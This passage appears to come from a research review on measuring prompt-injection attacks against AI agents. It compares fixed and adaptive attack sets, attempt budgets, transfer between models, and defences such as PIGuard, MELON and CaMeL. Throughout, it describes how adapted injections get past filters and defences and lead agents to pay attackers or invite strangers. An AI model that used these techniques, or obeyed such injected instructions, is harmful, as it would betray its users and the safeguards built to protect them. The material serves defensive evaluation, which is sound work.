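| AutoPI, full sweep | 0 | 0.6 | 529 | 10.4% | 42.9% |

PIMiner succeeds three times as often as AutoPI on the first attempt, but AutoPI's refining search overtakes it at equal compute because each AutoPI attempt uses much less compute. The search used only three-quarters of its allowance, so the comparison, if anything, slightly understates AutoPI's success.

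How training time is counted matters even more. Training the attacker in Climbing the Hill took an estimated 78 GPU-hours, more than the entire 51-hour limit. The attacker has attempts left only because Damianakis and Psounis spread those hours over about 99,000 attempts on two benchmarks. That is reasonable for a tester who will reuse the trained attacker, but someone who trained it to test one agent on AgentDojo would have reached the limit before the first attempt. If training time weren't counted at all, the attacker could have made 100 attempts per scenario and reached 87.4%.

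Even when attacks are compared at the same number of attempts, their ranking can reverse as that number grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that a trained jailbreak attacker, ADV-LLM, had a higher single-attempt success rate than random changes to letters. The random changes overtook it by 15 attempts, and at 1,000 attempts their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. They succeeded less often on average, but on a wider range of requests.

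A tester choosing between attackers can use a short trial to forecast which will do better with the full budget. Jones and colleagues tried this with a cheap and an expensive model writing the prompts. Their forecasts picked the better model 63% of the time, only slightly more often than the 54% they would have got by always picking the model that won more often. When the models' actual results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

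None of these units matches the limits on a real attacker, for whom computation may be the least important constraint. Each failed injection gives someone a chance to notice the attack. A criminal who emails one company's assistant may have only a few attempts, while one who plants text on a popular web page gets a new attempt with every agent that reads it but can't revise the text each time. Success rates are therefore worth reporting at small budgets as well as large ones.

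### Attempt curves in developers' reports

Developers of leading models now publish some results by number of attempts. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported them separately for different kinds of agent, with and without safeguards. According to VentureBeat's summary, attacks without safeguards on an agent that operated a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the figure at 200 attempts was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, a difference that a single average over both settings would have hidden.

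Newer models resist repeated attacks better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Gray Swan's attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Attacks on browser agents running Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. The later system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Damianakis and Psounis quote, still warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". The card's adaptive tests of coding and computer use deliberately give the attacker favorable conditions.

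Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows why attack success rates should be reported with the type of attacker as well as the number of attempts. Damianakis and Psounis report that Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 150 attempts by an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, an ASR@150 of 40%. When the attacker could use only turn injection, a form of structural spoofing, the model resisted in 36% of scenarios, an ASR@150 of 64%. An unrestricted attacker can also use turn injection, so a perfect search would have succeeded in at least 64% of scenarios. The 40% therefore reflects the attacker's weak search as well as the model's robustness.

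OpenAI had a related problem with GPT-Red, an attacker model that it trains in competition with defenders. Damianakis and Psounis report that GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender, and that OpenAI now requires it to avoid this. Extra attempts from such an attacker nearly repeat earlier ones, so its success curve can level off while the agent remains vulnerable to other techniques.

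Published figures at 15, 100, 150 and 200 attempts can't be converted into one another without knowing how much the success rate varies between scenarios. Readers can estimate that variation if the rate is given for several numbers of attempts on the same test, as in the Opus 4.5 results. A count of successes for each scenario would be better, if the attempts were independent and the tester did not stop at the first success.

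## Fixed attack sets compared with attacks adapted to the target

Many published success rates come from replaying a fixed attack set. This takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but a real attacker can rewrite an injection that fails. A tester can measure how much this matters by keeping the agent, the user's task and the attacker's goal the same and comparing the success rates of the original and revised injections.

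### Why the two scores diverge

A fixed attack set becomes less informative as models improve. When Ma and colleagues replayed AgentDojo's standard injection against undefended models, it succeeded in 58.6% of cases on GPT-4o-mini, 6.9% on GPT-5.4-mini and 0.3% (one case in 389) on Claude Haiku 4.5. With a success rate that low, the test can't show whether adding a defence to Haiku 4.5 helps.

Attackers also change what they write. Chen and colleagues collected injections from live websites between September 2025 and September 2026 and labelled each by attack type, position on the page and goal. They had seen 481 combinations of these labels by the end of 2025 and 614 by the end of the period, so a set frozen at the end of 2025 would lack 133 of them. The new combinations are limited evidence of change, since rare ones would keep appearing in a growing sample even if attackers never changed.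 A more convincing sign is that attempts to give the agent a new role rose from 21.4% of distinct injections in late 2025 to 34.8% in the third quarter of 2026.

Developers train models on known attacks, which can improve the score on similar attacks much more than it improves general resistance. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injections, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96% with an adaptive search. Training can also move the weakness elsewhere, as in an example that Damianakis and Psounis cite from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Early versions had learned to recognise injections in tool results, but this made them more likely to follow instructions planted in text that the user pasted, so a test set containing only tool results would have shown an improvement and missed the new weakness.

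Filters can learn what known injections look like. In one of Ma and colleagues' cases, a user asks an agent protected by the filter PIGuard to pay a bill that an attacker has altered. The fixed injection is a block of commands, and PIGuard removes nearly all of it. The adapted injection presents the same payment as ordinary billing details, with no sentence that reads as a command. PIGuard lets all of it through, and the agent pays the attacker.

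### Seven browser agents

Chen and colleagues compared original and adapted injections on 1,024 tasks built from their collection. Their search tried each original injection first and revised it after each failure, for up to 64 attempts in total. It could change the injection's wording, formatting and position on the page, but not the user's task or the rest of the page.

| Agent's model | Original injection, one attempt | Adapted, up to 64 attempts | Adapted, state-changing goals only |
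|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

Results on the original injections poorly predicted which agents would resist adapted ones. Kimi K2 tied for second safest on the originals but was the most vulnerable after adaptation. Sonnet 5 was more than three times as vulnerable as Kimi K2 on the originals (21 tasks against 6) but about a third as vulnerable after adaptation. With only seven agents, the rank correlation of about 0.33 between the first two columns is hard to distinguish from no relationship.

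The last column covers goals that require the agent to change something in an application. Most other goals only require the agent to give the user an altered answer. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were much more vulnerable to these answer-only goals, at 40.57% and 81.43%, so their overall rates overstate how often an attacker could make them take a harmful action.

Fixed injections also made a filter look more effective than it was. Chen and colleagues trained a detector on their own collection and placed it in front of the Flash-Lite agent.

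| Attack on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Without the detector | With the detector | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original injection | 4.00% | 1.37% | 66% |
| Adapted, 8 attempts | 78.91% | 60.35% | 24% |
| Adapted, 64 attempts | 93.55% | 84.18% | 10% |

The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections, but nearly all the successful attacks on the protected agent used pages that it had let through. It slowed the attacker down, which helps if someone is likely to notice repeated attempts. When there was no attack, it lowered the share of user tasks completed from 97.85% to 91.21%.

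### Ten defences on AgentDojo

Ma and colleagues compared AgentDojo's fixed injection with AutoDojo's adapted ones for ten defences on five models. They used 389 cases, with a search of six iterations for each injection. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini with no defence and with seven of the ten:

| Defence | How it works | Fixed injection | Adapted injection | User tasks completed without an attack |
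|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | Removes sentences that resemble injections | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | Removes sentences that resemble injections | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | Uses a language model to remove injected instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| DRIFT | Checks each action against a planned sequence | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls with rules based on the user's request | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
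| ROPE | Blocks sensitive values that come from untrusted text | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | Runs a program written from the user's request alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard and CaMeL both blocked the fixed injection every time. Adapted injections got past PIGuard in 28.0% of cases but never got past CaMeL. Both kinds of injection succeeded at least 39% of the time against each of the other three defences (a reminder, delimiters around tool outputs and a filter called PromptGuard).

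PIGuard's rate after adaptation was 28.0% on one model but between 0.8% and 10.5% on the other four, probably because those models resist more of the attacks that the filter lets through.

Progent held up well. The drop from 8.2% to 7.7% is only two cases, and the rate rose slightly on three other models but stayed below 5% on each. The test may overstate Progent's robustness a little, because the injections were adapted to a slightly different defence. Progent uses a language model to write and update its rules, and to save money Ma and colleagues used a cheaper model for this during the search than in the final test.

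### Twelve published defences under heavier attack

Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker much more computation and information. They took twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and for each one chose the attack they thought most likely to break it. Eight protected agents on AgentDojo, and the other four dealt with jailbreaks or injections into models without tools.

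Attacks adapted to the target succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two of the defences only change the prompt, one by marking the boundaries of the untrusted text and the other by repeating the user's request after it. Attack success rates against these two rose from as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks to over 95% with adapted ones. Adapted attacks also succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters.

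PIGuard was the exception among the filters, with an attack success rate of 71%. That is far above AutoDojo's 28.0%, but the attacker could see the filter's confidence score and had up to 800 attempts per scenario, and the models and task suites also differed. An adapted success rate therefore depends on the attacker and the number of attempts allowed, and a stronger attacker may still do better. On a subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while human competitors collectively broke all of them.

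Attacks on MELON, a defence that re-runs the agent without the user's request, succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked. The success rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew that the second run only asks for a summary of the tool outputs, and so could write an injection that told the agent to ignore the injection when summarising.

A defence that eventually breaks can still make an attack much harder. In one scenario from the human competition, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on, compared with 0.4% when MELON protected it. The benefit varied by model, and for GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting, the rates were 1.9% without MELON and 2.4% with it.

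The filter results also don't show that adaptation will break every model. The filters were tested on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the same search had broken in every scenario without a defence. An injection that got past the filter would have been less likely to succeed against a more resistant model.

### Where adaptation gained little

Against Claude Haiku 5.5, AgentDojo's fixed injection broke 4 of the 97 scenarios that Damianakis and Psounis tested. PIMiner and Climbing the Hill each broke 5. AutoPI's two searches, with up to 601 attempts per scenario, broke 6 each and 7 combined. AutoDojo ran on 57 of the scenarios and broke 4, the same number as the fixed injection.

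The fixed injection broke 4.1% of scenarios on Haiku 5.5 and 10.4% on Qwen3.6-35B, while the best adaptive attacks broke 6.2% and 84.1%. The fixed score was therefore quite accurate for Haiku but far too low for Qwen, and no one could have predicted such a large difference from the fixed scores alone.

The Haiku 5.5 result may partly reflect weak attackers. Apart from Climbing the Hill, which uses a small trained model, all of them used Qwen3.6-35B to write the injections, and a stronger writer might do better. Results for the older Haiku 4.5 also give some reason for caution. Ma and colleagues' adapted injections succeeded against it in only 1.8% of cases, but Chen and colleagues' succeeded in 78.81% of tasks. The two studies used different tasks, feedback and budgets, so both figures can be right, but the low one didn't show that Haiku 4.5 would resist a different adaptive attack.

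However, Sonnet 5's rate on state-changing goals was only 7.90%, close to the best result against Haiku 5.5 on AgentDojo, where most goals are also actions. Some recent models seem to resist this kind of attack even when the attacker adapts.

Defences that restrict an agent's actions resist rewording for a different reason. In CaMeL, one model writes a program from the user's request before it sees any untrusted text. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't call tools, and fixed policies check where each tool call's arguments came from. Rewriting a bill may change what the second model reads from it, but it can't add a tool call to the program. Attacks on CaMeL succeeded less than 2% of the time on all five models that Ma and colleagues tested, with both fixed and adapted injections. The protection depends on correct policies and made the agents much less useful.

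DRIFT is easier to influence because a language model checks the agent's actions during the run. Adapting the attacks to DRIFT more than doubled their success rate on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Haiku 4.5, though the highest of the three rates was only 9.0%.

Damianakis and Psounis also took 351 scenarios in which AutoPI's attacks had worked on undefended Qwen3.6-35B, and replayed one working injection from each against three defences. The injections worked again in 7.7% of scenarios with Progent, 2.6% with DRIFT and 8.3% with ROPE. AutoPI had not adapted the injections to these defences, so an attacker who did would probably succeed more often. The defences also lowered the share of completed user tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points, which makes the low attack success rates less impressive. With Progent on the AgentDyn benchmark, GPT-4o-mini completed 6.7% of user tasks, down from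 46.7%, while 12.7% of adapted attacks still succeeded.

### Adaptation or just more attempts

In several of these comparisons, the fixed injection gets one attempt and the adaptive search gets dozens or hundreds. Part of the adaptive search's gain could come from rerunning the same text, because an agent's output is random, and part could come from trying new texts, even without feedback. Only the rest comes from revising injections in response to the target's behavior. None of the four studies separates all three effects, but their results limit how much of the gain repetition can explain.

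For a given average success rate, repeated attempts help most when every task has the same rate. This gives an upper limit on what Chen and colleagues could have achieved by replaying the original injections 64 times in independent runs. The original injection succeeded against Kimi K2 on 6 of 1,024 tasks, so the limit is about

$$1-\left(1-\frac{6}{1024}\right)^{64}\approx 31\%.$$

The adapted rate was 95%, so repetition can't explain most of the gain. The same calculation gives 31% for Haiku 4.5 and 27% for GPT-5.5, compared with adapted rates of 79% and 65%. Each limit is based on five or six successes, but accounting for the uncertainty from such small counts raises the limits only to about 50% to 60%.

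The calculation is less helpful for Sonnet 5, where repetition could have reached at most 73% and the adapted search reached only 31%. For Flash-Lite, the limit for repetition at 64 attempts is 93%, almost exactly the adapted rate. At eight attempts, however, the limit is 28%, and the adapted search reached 79%. A tester who reported only the 64-attempt result would miss this evidence that changing the injections mattered.

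Repetition explains even less when the target behaves the same way each time. PIGuard gives the same sentence the same score on every run, so replaying the fixed injection a hundred times would almost certainly leave its success rate at zero. In AutoPI's tests, Qwen3.6-35B always output its most likely next token, so replaying the fixed injection would have changed little. The rise from 10.4% to 67.0% with 529 attempts therefore came almost entirely from new texts.

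It is harder to tell whether feedback was needed to produce those new texts. AutoDojo got most of its result against PIGuard within two iterations, so later feedback added little. AutoPI's sweep broke 24.4% of scenarios before it began using a judge's feedback and 42.9% by the end, but the feedback rounds also used up to 396 more attempts.

Damianakis and Psounis compare attacks with equal numbers of attempts. On the first attempt against Qwen3.6-35B, Climbing the Hill broke about four times as many scenarios as the fixed injection, and PIMiner about three times as many. But PIMiner had built its library of strategies on AgentDojo with this model, so it had adapted to the target. Climbing the Hill had trained only on other models and another benchmark, so its higher first-attempt rate shows that it produces better injections in general. Some of the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks therefore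 comes from weak fixed injections, and a tester could narrow the gap by replacing them with newer ones.

A direct experiment would give three attackers the same scenarios and number of attempts. One would replay the fixed injection, one would write new variants without seeing any results, and one would revise its injections using feedback. Comparing the last two would show how much feedback helps.

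### What a fixed set is still good for

A fixed set works well as a regression test, which checks whether a change to the agent has made it worse. The injections stay the same, so a difference in results between two versions comes from the agent or from chance. An adaptive search needs many more runs and adds its own randomness, which can hide a small change. Confirmed successes from earlier adaptive campaigns are especially useful in a fixed set because they show whether an old weakness has come back.

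With a fixed attack set, a rise in the success rate is easier to interpret than a fall. If the attacks succeeded in 10 of 500 scenarios last month and succeed in 40 now, the agent has very probably become more vulnerable to those injections. If the number falls from 40 to 10, the agent may be more resistant in general, or its developer may have trained it on texts similar to those in the set.

Fixed sets also allow comparison over time. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of attacks from the public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, which gives readers a common test for successive models. The comparison is more trustworthy if developers keep the set out of training. Recording when each attack was observed, as Chen and colleagues do for live injections, also lets testers check a detector on attacks that appeared after the detector's training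 data was collected. When a set becomes too old, testers can run it alongside its replacement for a while to keep the two series of results comparable. Fixed sets are much less reliable for ranking different agents, as the results for Kimi K2 and Sonnet 5 show.

A fixed set also gives a lower bound on vulnerability. If a replayed injection succeeds and the success checker was right, an attacker can break that scenario, even if an adaptive search later fails to. Adaptive searches miss some of these cases. On undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, AgentDojo's fixed injection succeeded in 50.4% of cases and AutoDojo's adapted injections in 34.7%, partly because AutoDojo may not return an injection it started from. A tester should count a scenario as broken if either method breaks it.

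## Results across models, tasks, goals and entry points

A successful injection is a result about one model, one user request, one attacker goal and one entry point. If any of these changes, the same text may fail, or a text that failed before may work. An injection transfers when it succeeds on a target or scenario it wasn't made for. A success on one agent may therefore be a warning about others, but a failed replay may give testers false reassurance.

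### Transfer between models

The largest transfer experiment used attacks from a public competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, in which 464 participants made about 271,000 attempts on 13 models. The organisers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all, and ran each attack once on every model.

| Model that the attacks had originally beaten | Success rate on other models |
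|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | 44–81% on every other model |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% on Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Opus 4.5, 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that succeeded against the most robust model also worked on almost all the others, but attacks that succeeded against a vulnerable model almost never worked on the most robust ones. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that, to get past strong safety training, an attack has to exploit some general weakness in how models follow instructions. One group of 63 nearly identical injections supports this idea. They present the situation as a simulation with a control panel, and they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

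Failed replays are weak evidence that a robust model will resist direct attacks. None of the Qwen attacks worked on Opus 4.5, but participants who attacked it directly hijacked it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds.

The 44–81% range is harder to interpret because the 44 attacks come only from scenarios in which a participant successfully attacked Opus 4.5, and those scenarios may be easy to attack on every model. A fairer comparison would use the same scenarios for every row of the table. Participants could also develop an attack on one model and submit it against another, so some of the "Opus attacks" may have been first written for weaker models.

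Another problem with overall transfer rates is that the set includes each model's own attacks. About 67 of the 2,679 attacks (2.5%) worked on Opus 4.5. Its own 44 attacks succeeded at least half the time when rerun, so they account for 22 or more of the 67. Attacks from other models therefore worked on Opus 4.5 at most about 1.7% of the time.

Two models had not been in the competition, so none of the attacks had been developed against them. One of them was Gemini 3 Pro, against which 16% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 45% against the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacks developed against Gemini 2.5 Pro can't explain this gap. There were at most $9\times 41=369$ of them, and even if all 369 had worked again, the remaining attacks would still have succeeded about 36% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro seems to resist these attacks better, though nobody had adapted an attack to it.

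The other new target, Kimi K2 with reasoning turned off, was vulnerable to 35% of the attacks, compared with 30% for the version with reasoning. Reasoning may lower the rate by more than five percentage points, since participants had made some of the attacks specifically for the reasoning version.

### Asymmetry from the denominators

The same asymmetry appears in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* by Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), but there it follows from arithmetic. They tested six models from 2025 on copies of popular websites, using injections designed to persuade the agent to click a button or link to an attacker's site. They tested every model on the same 630 combinations of task and injection.

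Injections that worked on GPT-5, the least vulnerable model, transferred to the other models 82.5% of the time on average. Those that worked on DeepSeek-R1, the most vulnerable model, transferred only 39.1% of the time. Korgul and colleagues conclude that attackers should develop injections against the most robust agent.

Suppose that $A$ and $B$ are the sets of cases in which two models were hijacked. The transfer rate from the first model to the second is

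$$T(A\to B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|}.$$

GPT-5 was hijacked in 80 cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 273, with 71 cases in common. The transfer rate is $71/80=88.8\%$ from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1 and $71/273=26.0\%$ from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5. The rates differ only because DeepSeek-R1 was hijacked in more cases.

If failures on GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 were unrelated, both models would fail on about $80\times 273/630\approx 35$ of the same cases. The actual overlap is twice that, so the models share weaknesses. However, some of these weaknesses come from the form of the attack. Buttons accounted for 77 of the 80 successes on GPT-5 and 191 of the 273 on DeepSeek-R1. If about half the cases used buttons, this shared susceptibility to buttons alone would raise the expected overlap from 35 to about 47.

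A model can also be a good source of transferable attacks without being robust. Llama 4 Maverick completed only 22% of its tasks when it wasn't under attack, so it may often have failed to reach the injection or act on it. The injections that did work on it transferred to other models 70% of the time on average, slightly more often than those from the much more capable Claude Sonnet 3.7. A high transfer rate may just mean that a model was rarely hijacked, for whatever reason.

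### Tasks that fail on every agent

Chen and colleagues adapted injections separately to each of seven browser agents. On 284 of the 1,024 tasks (27.73%), the injections succeeded against all seven. This result doesn't measure whether the same injection transfers between agents, because a different text could have worked on each one.

The shared figure could be at most 30.66%, the attack success rate on Claude Sonnet 5, the most resistant agent. About nine in ten of the tasks that failed on Sonnet 5 therefore failed on every other agent too. If the agents had failed independently, the expected overlap would be the product of the seven success rates, only about 12%.

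Most of these shared failures must involve goals that only alter the agent's answer, because attacks with state-changing goals succeeded against Sonnet 5 on only about two dozen tasks. The choice of attacker goals can therefore make the same group of agents look uniformly weak or fairly strong.

### Goals close to the user's task

AgentDojo's attacker goals usually have little to do with what the user asked for. An agent might learn to reject such requests because they look out of place, but still accept a small change to the task it is already doing. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Task, Off Track* with what they call near-target injections.

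In one banking task, the user wants to set up a recurring payment for the same amount as their usual Spotify payment, which is 50. The benchmark's fixed goal is to change the user's password. One near-target goal moves the payment to the following day, and another raises the amount to 51.

To construct such goals, Gong and colleagues gave a language model the user's task and a correct next action or answer. The model wrote a similar outcome that was either incorrect or harmful, along with an injection requesting it. Automatic checks removed outcomes that were still acceptable. For agents, they also removed outcomes that a test model could not carry out when instructed to. Three people then reviewed a sample and, by majority vote, judged 98% of the incorrect agent goals and 92% of the harmful ones to be valid.

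Each model had three attempts per sample. A sample is one place in a task where the agent reads the injection. The injections were plain instructions with no added persuasion, and Gong and colleagues did not adapt them to any model. The table shows the resulting ASR@3.

| Model | AgentDojo: fixed goal | AgentDojo: incorrect | AgentDojo: harmful | AgentDyn: fixed goal | AgentDyn: incorrect | AgentDyn: harmful |
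|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 16.5% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% | 1.0% | 16.8% | 4.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% | 0.0% | 35.3% | 11.8% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% | 6.3% | 31.6% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% | 0.0% | 41.0% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% | 1.0% | 43.4% | 10.4% |
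| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% | 2.1% | 32.0% | 14.7% |

Near-target goals succeeded more often than fixed ones for every model on both benchmarks. The ranking of models also depended on the goal. On AgentDojo, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest attack success rate for incorrect outcomes but a lower rate for harmful ones than Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On AgentDyn, fixed goals never succeeded against GLM-5.3, while goals of causing incorrect outcomes succeeded in 41.0% of samples.

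The gap was also large when models only had to answer questions, summarise documents or complete code. For Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, ASR@3 rose from 3.2% with fixed goals to 36.7% with incorrect ones. Training against out-of-place requests seems to have given it only partial protection.

The comparison on agents probably exaggerates the gap, because near-target and fixed goals have different success checks. A near-target attack on a tool call succeeds if the agent makes the specified call with the right key arguments, while a fixed goal must change the simulated environment, which may take several steps. Also, only the near-target goals were screened for feasibility. The goals differ in severity too, since a payment one day late does less damage than a stolen password.

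Gong and colleagues changed the attacker's goal, so their results don't show whether a near-target injection would help an attacker with a fixed goal, such as getting the password. For a developer, though, a payment to the right person for the wrong amount is still a failure, and a fuzzer that uses only AgentDojo's goals would never test for it.

### Vague requests and exposed places

The user's request affects the result even when the injection and the attacker's goal stay the same. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's user tasks by how much the user leaves to outside text. In a fully specified task, the user gives the action and all its details, such as a new postal address. In a parameter-open task, the user names the action but leaves a detail to a document, such as when asking the agent to pay a bill saved in a file. In an action-open task, the user leaves the action itself to a document,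 such as when asking the agent to do everything on an online to-do list.

AgentDojo's fixed injection succeeded in 87.5% of action-open cases on an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the other two kinds of case. Filters helped less when the user had left more of the task open. After AutoDojo adapted the injections to the filter PIGuard, they succeeded in 54.2% of action-open cases and 17.3% of fully specified ones. If the agent expects a list of things to do, an attacker can add an item that doesn't look like a hidden command.

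The pattern makes sense, but the action-open group may contain only 24 cases, since all the percentages Ma and colleagues give for it are multiples of 1/24. The groups also differ in their tools and attacker goals, so vagueness may not explain the whole gap.

Defences that restrict actions did not show this pattern. With Progent, DRIFT or ROPE, attacks succeeded in at most 11% of cases of each kind. For many action-open requests, Progent and DRIFT allow only tools that read data, so an injection can't trigger a payment however naturally it fits the list. This restriction may also stop the agent from doing what the user wanted.

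Where the agent finds the injection can matter as much as the request. Korgul and colleagues tested injections in four places on a copy of LinkedIn, using three open models and a user who wanted to know where a job candidate could legally work. Injections succeeded 52% of the time in the candidate's "About" section, 29% in a recommendation, 9% in the candidate's own post and 4% in a random post. When the user told the agent to check the "About" section, the success rate rose to 59% there and fell in the other three places, so the user's request partly determines which text the agent reads and trusts.

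The form of the attack also affected its success rate. On an email task with 35 matched pairs of injections, those using buttons succeeded 46% to 66% of the time across three models, while those using links succeeded 6% to 9% of the time. A tester who used only links would have concluded that all three agents were fairly safe on this task.

Small references to the user's task can have a similar effect. Korgul and colleagues changed at most 20% of the words in their injections so that, for example, "the content" became "the event details". On a calendar task, successes rose from 7 to 39 out of 210. On a food-delivery task, they rose from 14 to 35, although DeepSeek-R1 became slightly less vulnerable. How effective a wording is therefore also depends on the user's task.

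### ASPIRE's comparison with earlier fuzzers

Most fuzzers keep the user's request, the entry point and the attacker's goal fixed while they search for a better injection. ASPIRE, built by He and colleagues, varies all three. It lists the places where the agent reads outside text and the tools that could do harm, and maps possible routes between them in a graph. Its Explore and Exploit experts then propose tests. Another model writes an injection to plant in the chosen place and an ordinary user request that should lead the agent to read it.

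Against an agent running on Gemini 3.7 Flash, ASPIRE had an attack success rate of 52.4% on AgentDojo's environments. VeriGrey and the black-box fuzzer AgentXploit reached at most 0.7%. The gap was about as large against an agent that plans its steps before executing them, where ASPIRE reached 54.1%.

These percentages measure success on different sets of cases. ASPIRE's 52.4% is the share of successful tests among those it chose to run. When the Exploit expert extends an attack that already works, it adds tests that are likely to succeed. The earlier fuzzers had to attack the benchmark's scenarios, including those in which the agent may be very hard to hijack.

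A fuzzer's success rate per test can also be much lower than the share of goals it achieves. With the same number of runs as VeriGrey's original evaluation (9,700 for about 844 attacker goals), a 0.7% success rate would mean about 68 successes, enough to achieve as many as 8% of the goals.

He and colleagues also ran VeriGrey on the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, where it achieved 67.8% of the goals, averaged over AgentDojo's four suites. They conclude that newer models resist such attacks much better. That is probably right, but the drop from 67.8% to 0.7% exaggerates the improvement if 67.8% is a share of goals and 0.7% is a share of tests.

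When He and colleagues added a defence called Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, ASPIRE's success rate in the workspace suite rose from 35.4% to 47.7%. They suggest that the markers may have made the injections easier for the model to read, or that clear refusals may have helped ASPIRE find better attacks sooner. If the refusals were the cause, the success rate could have risen without the agent becoming more vulnerable, because ASPIRE would have run a different mix of tests.

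Still, the comparison shows that an agent can be vulnerable in an environment even when attacks in the benchmark's own scenarios there almost never succeed. In one Slack test, ASPIRE put an injection in a channel's title and left the channel empty. The agent took email addresses from the title and invited strangers to the workspace. A search that only rewrites message text would miss this weakness.

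It is less clear which of ASPIRE's changes matter most. A general-purpose attacker agent that could design and revise its own tests scored 0.0%, so freedom to vary the test is not enough. ASPIRE without its graph also scored 0.0% in every suite, but this may be because the remaining parts could no longer construct workable tests. If so, the result is weak evidence about the value of varying the request or the entry point.

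Vague requests may explain part of ASPIRE's success. In one of He and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to review their schedule and handle any follow-ups, which is action-open by Ma and colleagues' definition. To test this explanation, an evaluator could run VeriGrey on the same fixed requests and entry points that ASPIRE found, then compare the share of these scenarios in which each tool succeeds within the same number of attempts.

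### Varying only the user's request

In *PI-Hunter*, He, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) mutate the user's requests and leave the injections unchanged, which reverses the usual procedure. They assume a developer has an agent connected to sources that may already contain hidden instructions. The tool writes ordinary requests that should make the agent open each source and quote or summarise what it finds. A language model checks the run for signs of an injection and suggests how to change the request. Once the tool finds an injection, it temporarily blocks that route to steer the search towards other sources.

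PI-Hunter's main measure is recall, the share of planted injections or compromised sources that it finds. Recall differs from attack success rate because it also counts injections that the agent quotes without obeying. On AgentDojo with a Gemini 3.1 Pro agent and injections from AgentVigil, PI-Hunter found 83% of the compromised sources, while a general-purpose attacker agent found 26%.

Much of the benefit comes from covering the sources deliberately. With a Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, fuzzing found 19% of compromised sources when it started from general requests and 48% when it started from separate requests for each source. Choosing mutations by feedback also helped, but less, since random mutation still found 36%.

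A fuzzer's user requests therefore determine which entry points it tests. A tester who records whether the agent read each injection, as Shahriyar and colleagues do, can write new requests for any entry point the agent never reached.

### What to vary and what to hold out

A campaign can support a general claim that an agent resists injection only if it varies the entry point, the technique, the attacker's goal and the user's request, as well as the wording. The goals should include actions unrelated to the user's task and small changes to that task, and the requests should range from precise to vague. The model can stay the same if the claim is about one agent.

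Testing every combination quickly requires too many runs. Six entry points, five techniques, five goals and three kinds of request give 450 combinations, or 9,000 runs at 20 attempts each. Software testers often start with a smaller set in which every pair of values appears together at least once, which here requires at least 30 combinations. This is a reasonable first pass, but it can miss a weakness that appears only with a particular combination of entry point, technique and goal, so the adaptive search should then test combinations outside the set.

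A claim that the results carry over to new cases needs a held-out test, and the test's design depends on what is new about those cases.

To test whether injections transfer to a new model, the tester should write, score and select them without using that model, then replay them unchanged on both the new model and the original. A 25% success rate on the new model suggests strong transfer if the same injections now work only 30% of the time on the original, but weak transfer if they work every time. Replay measures only whether these injections carry over, so the tester has to run a fresh adaptive search against the new model to find out whether it resists attack.

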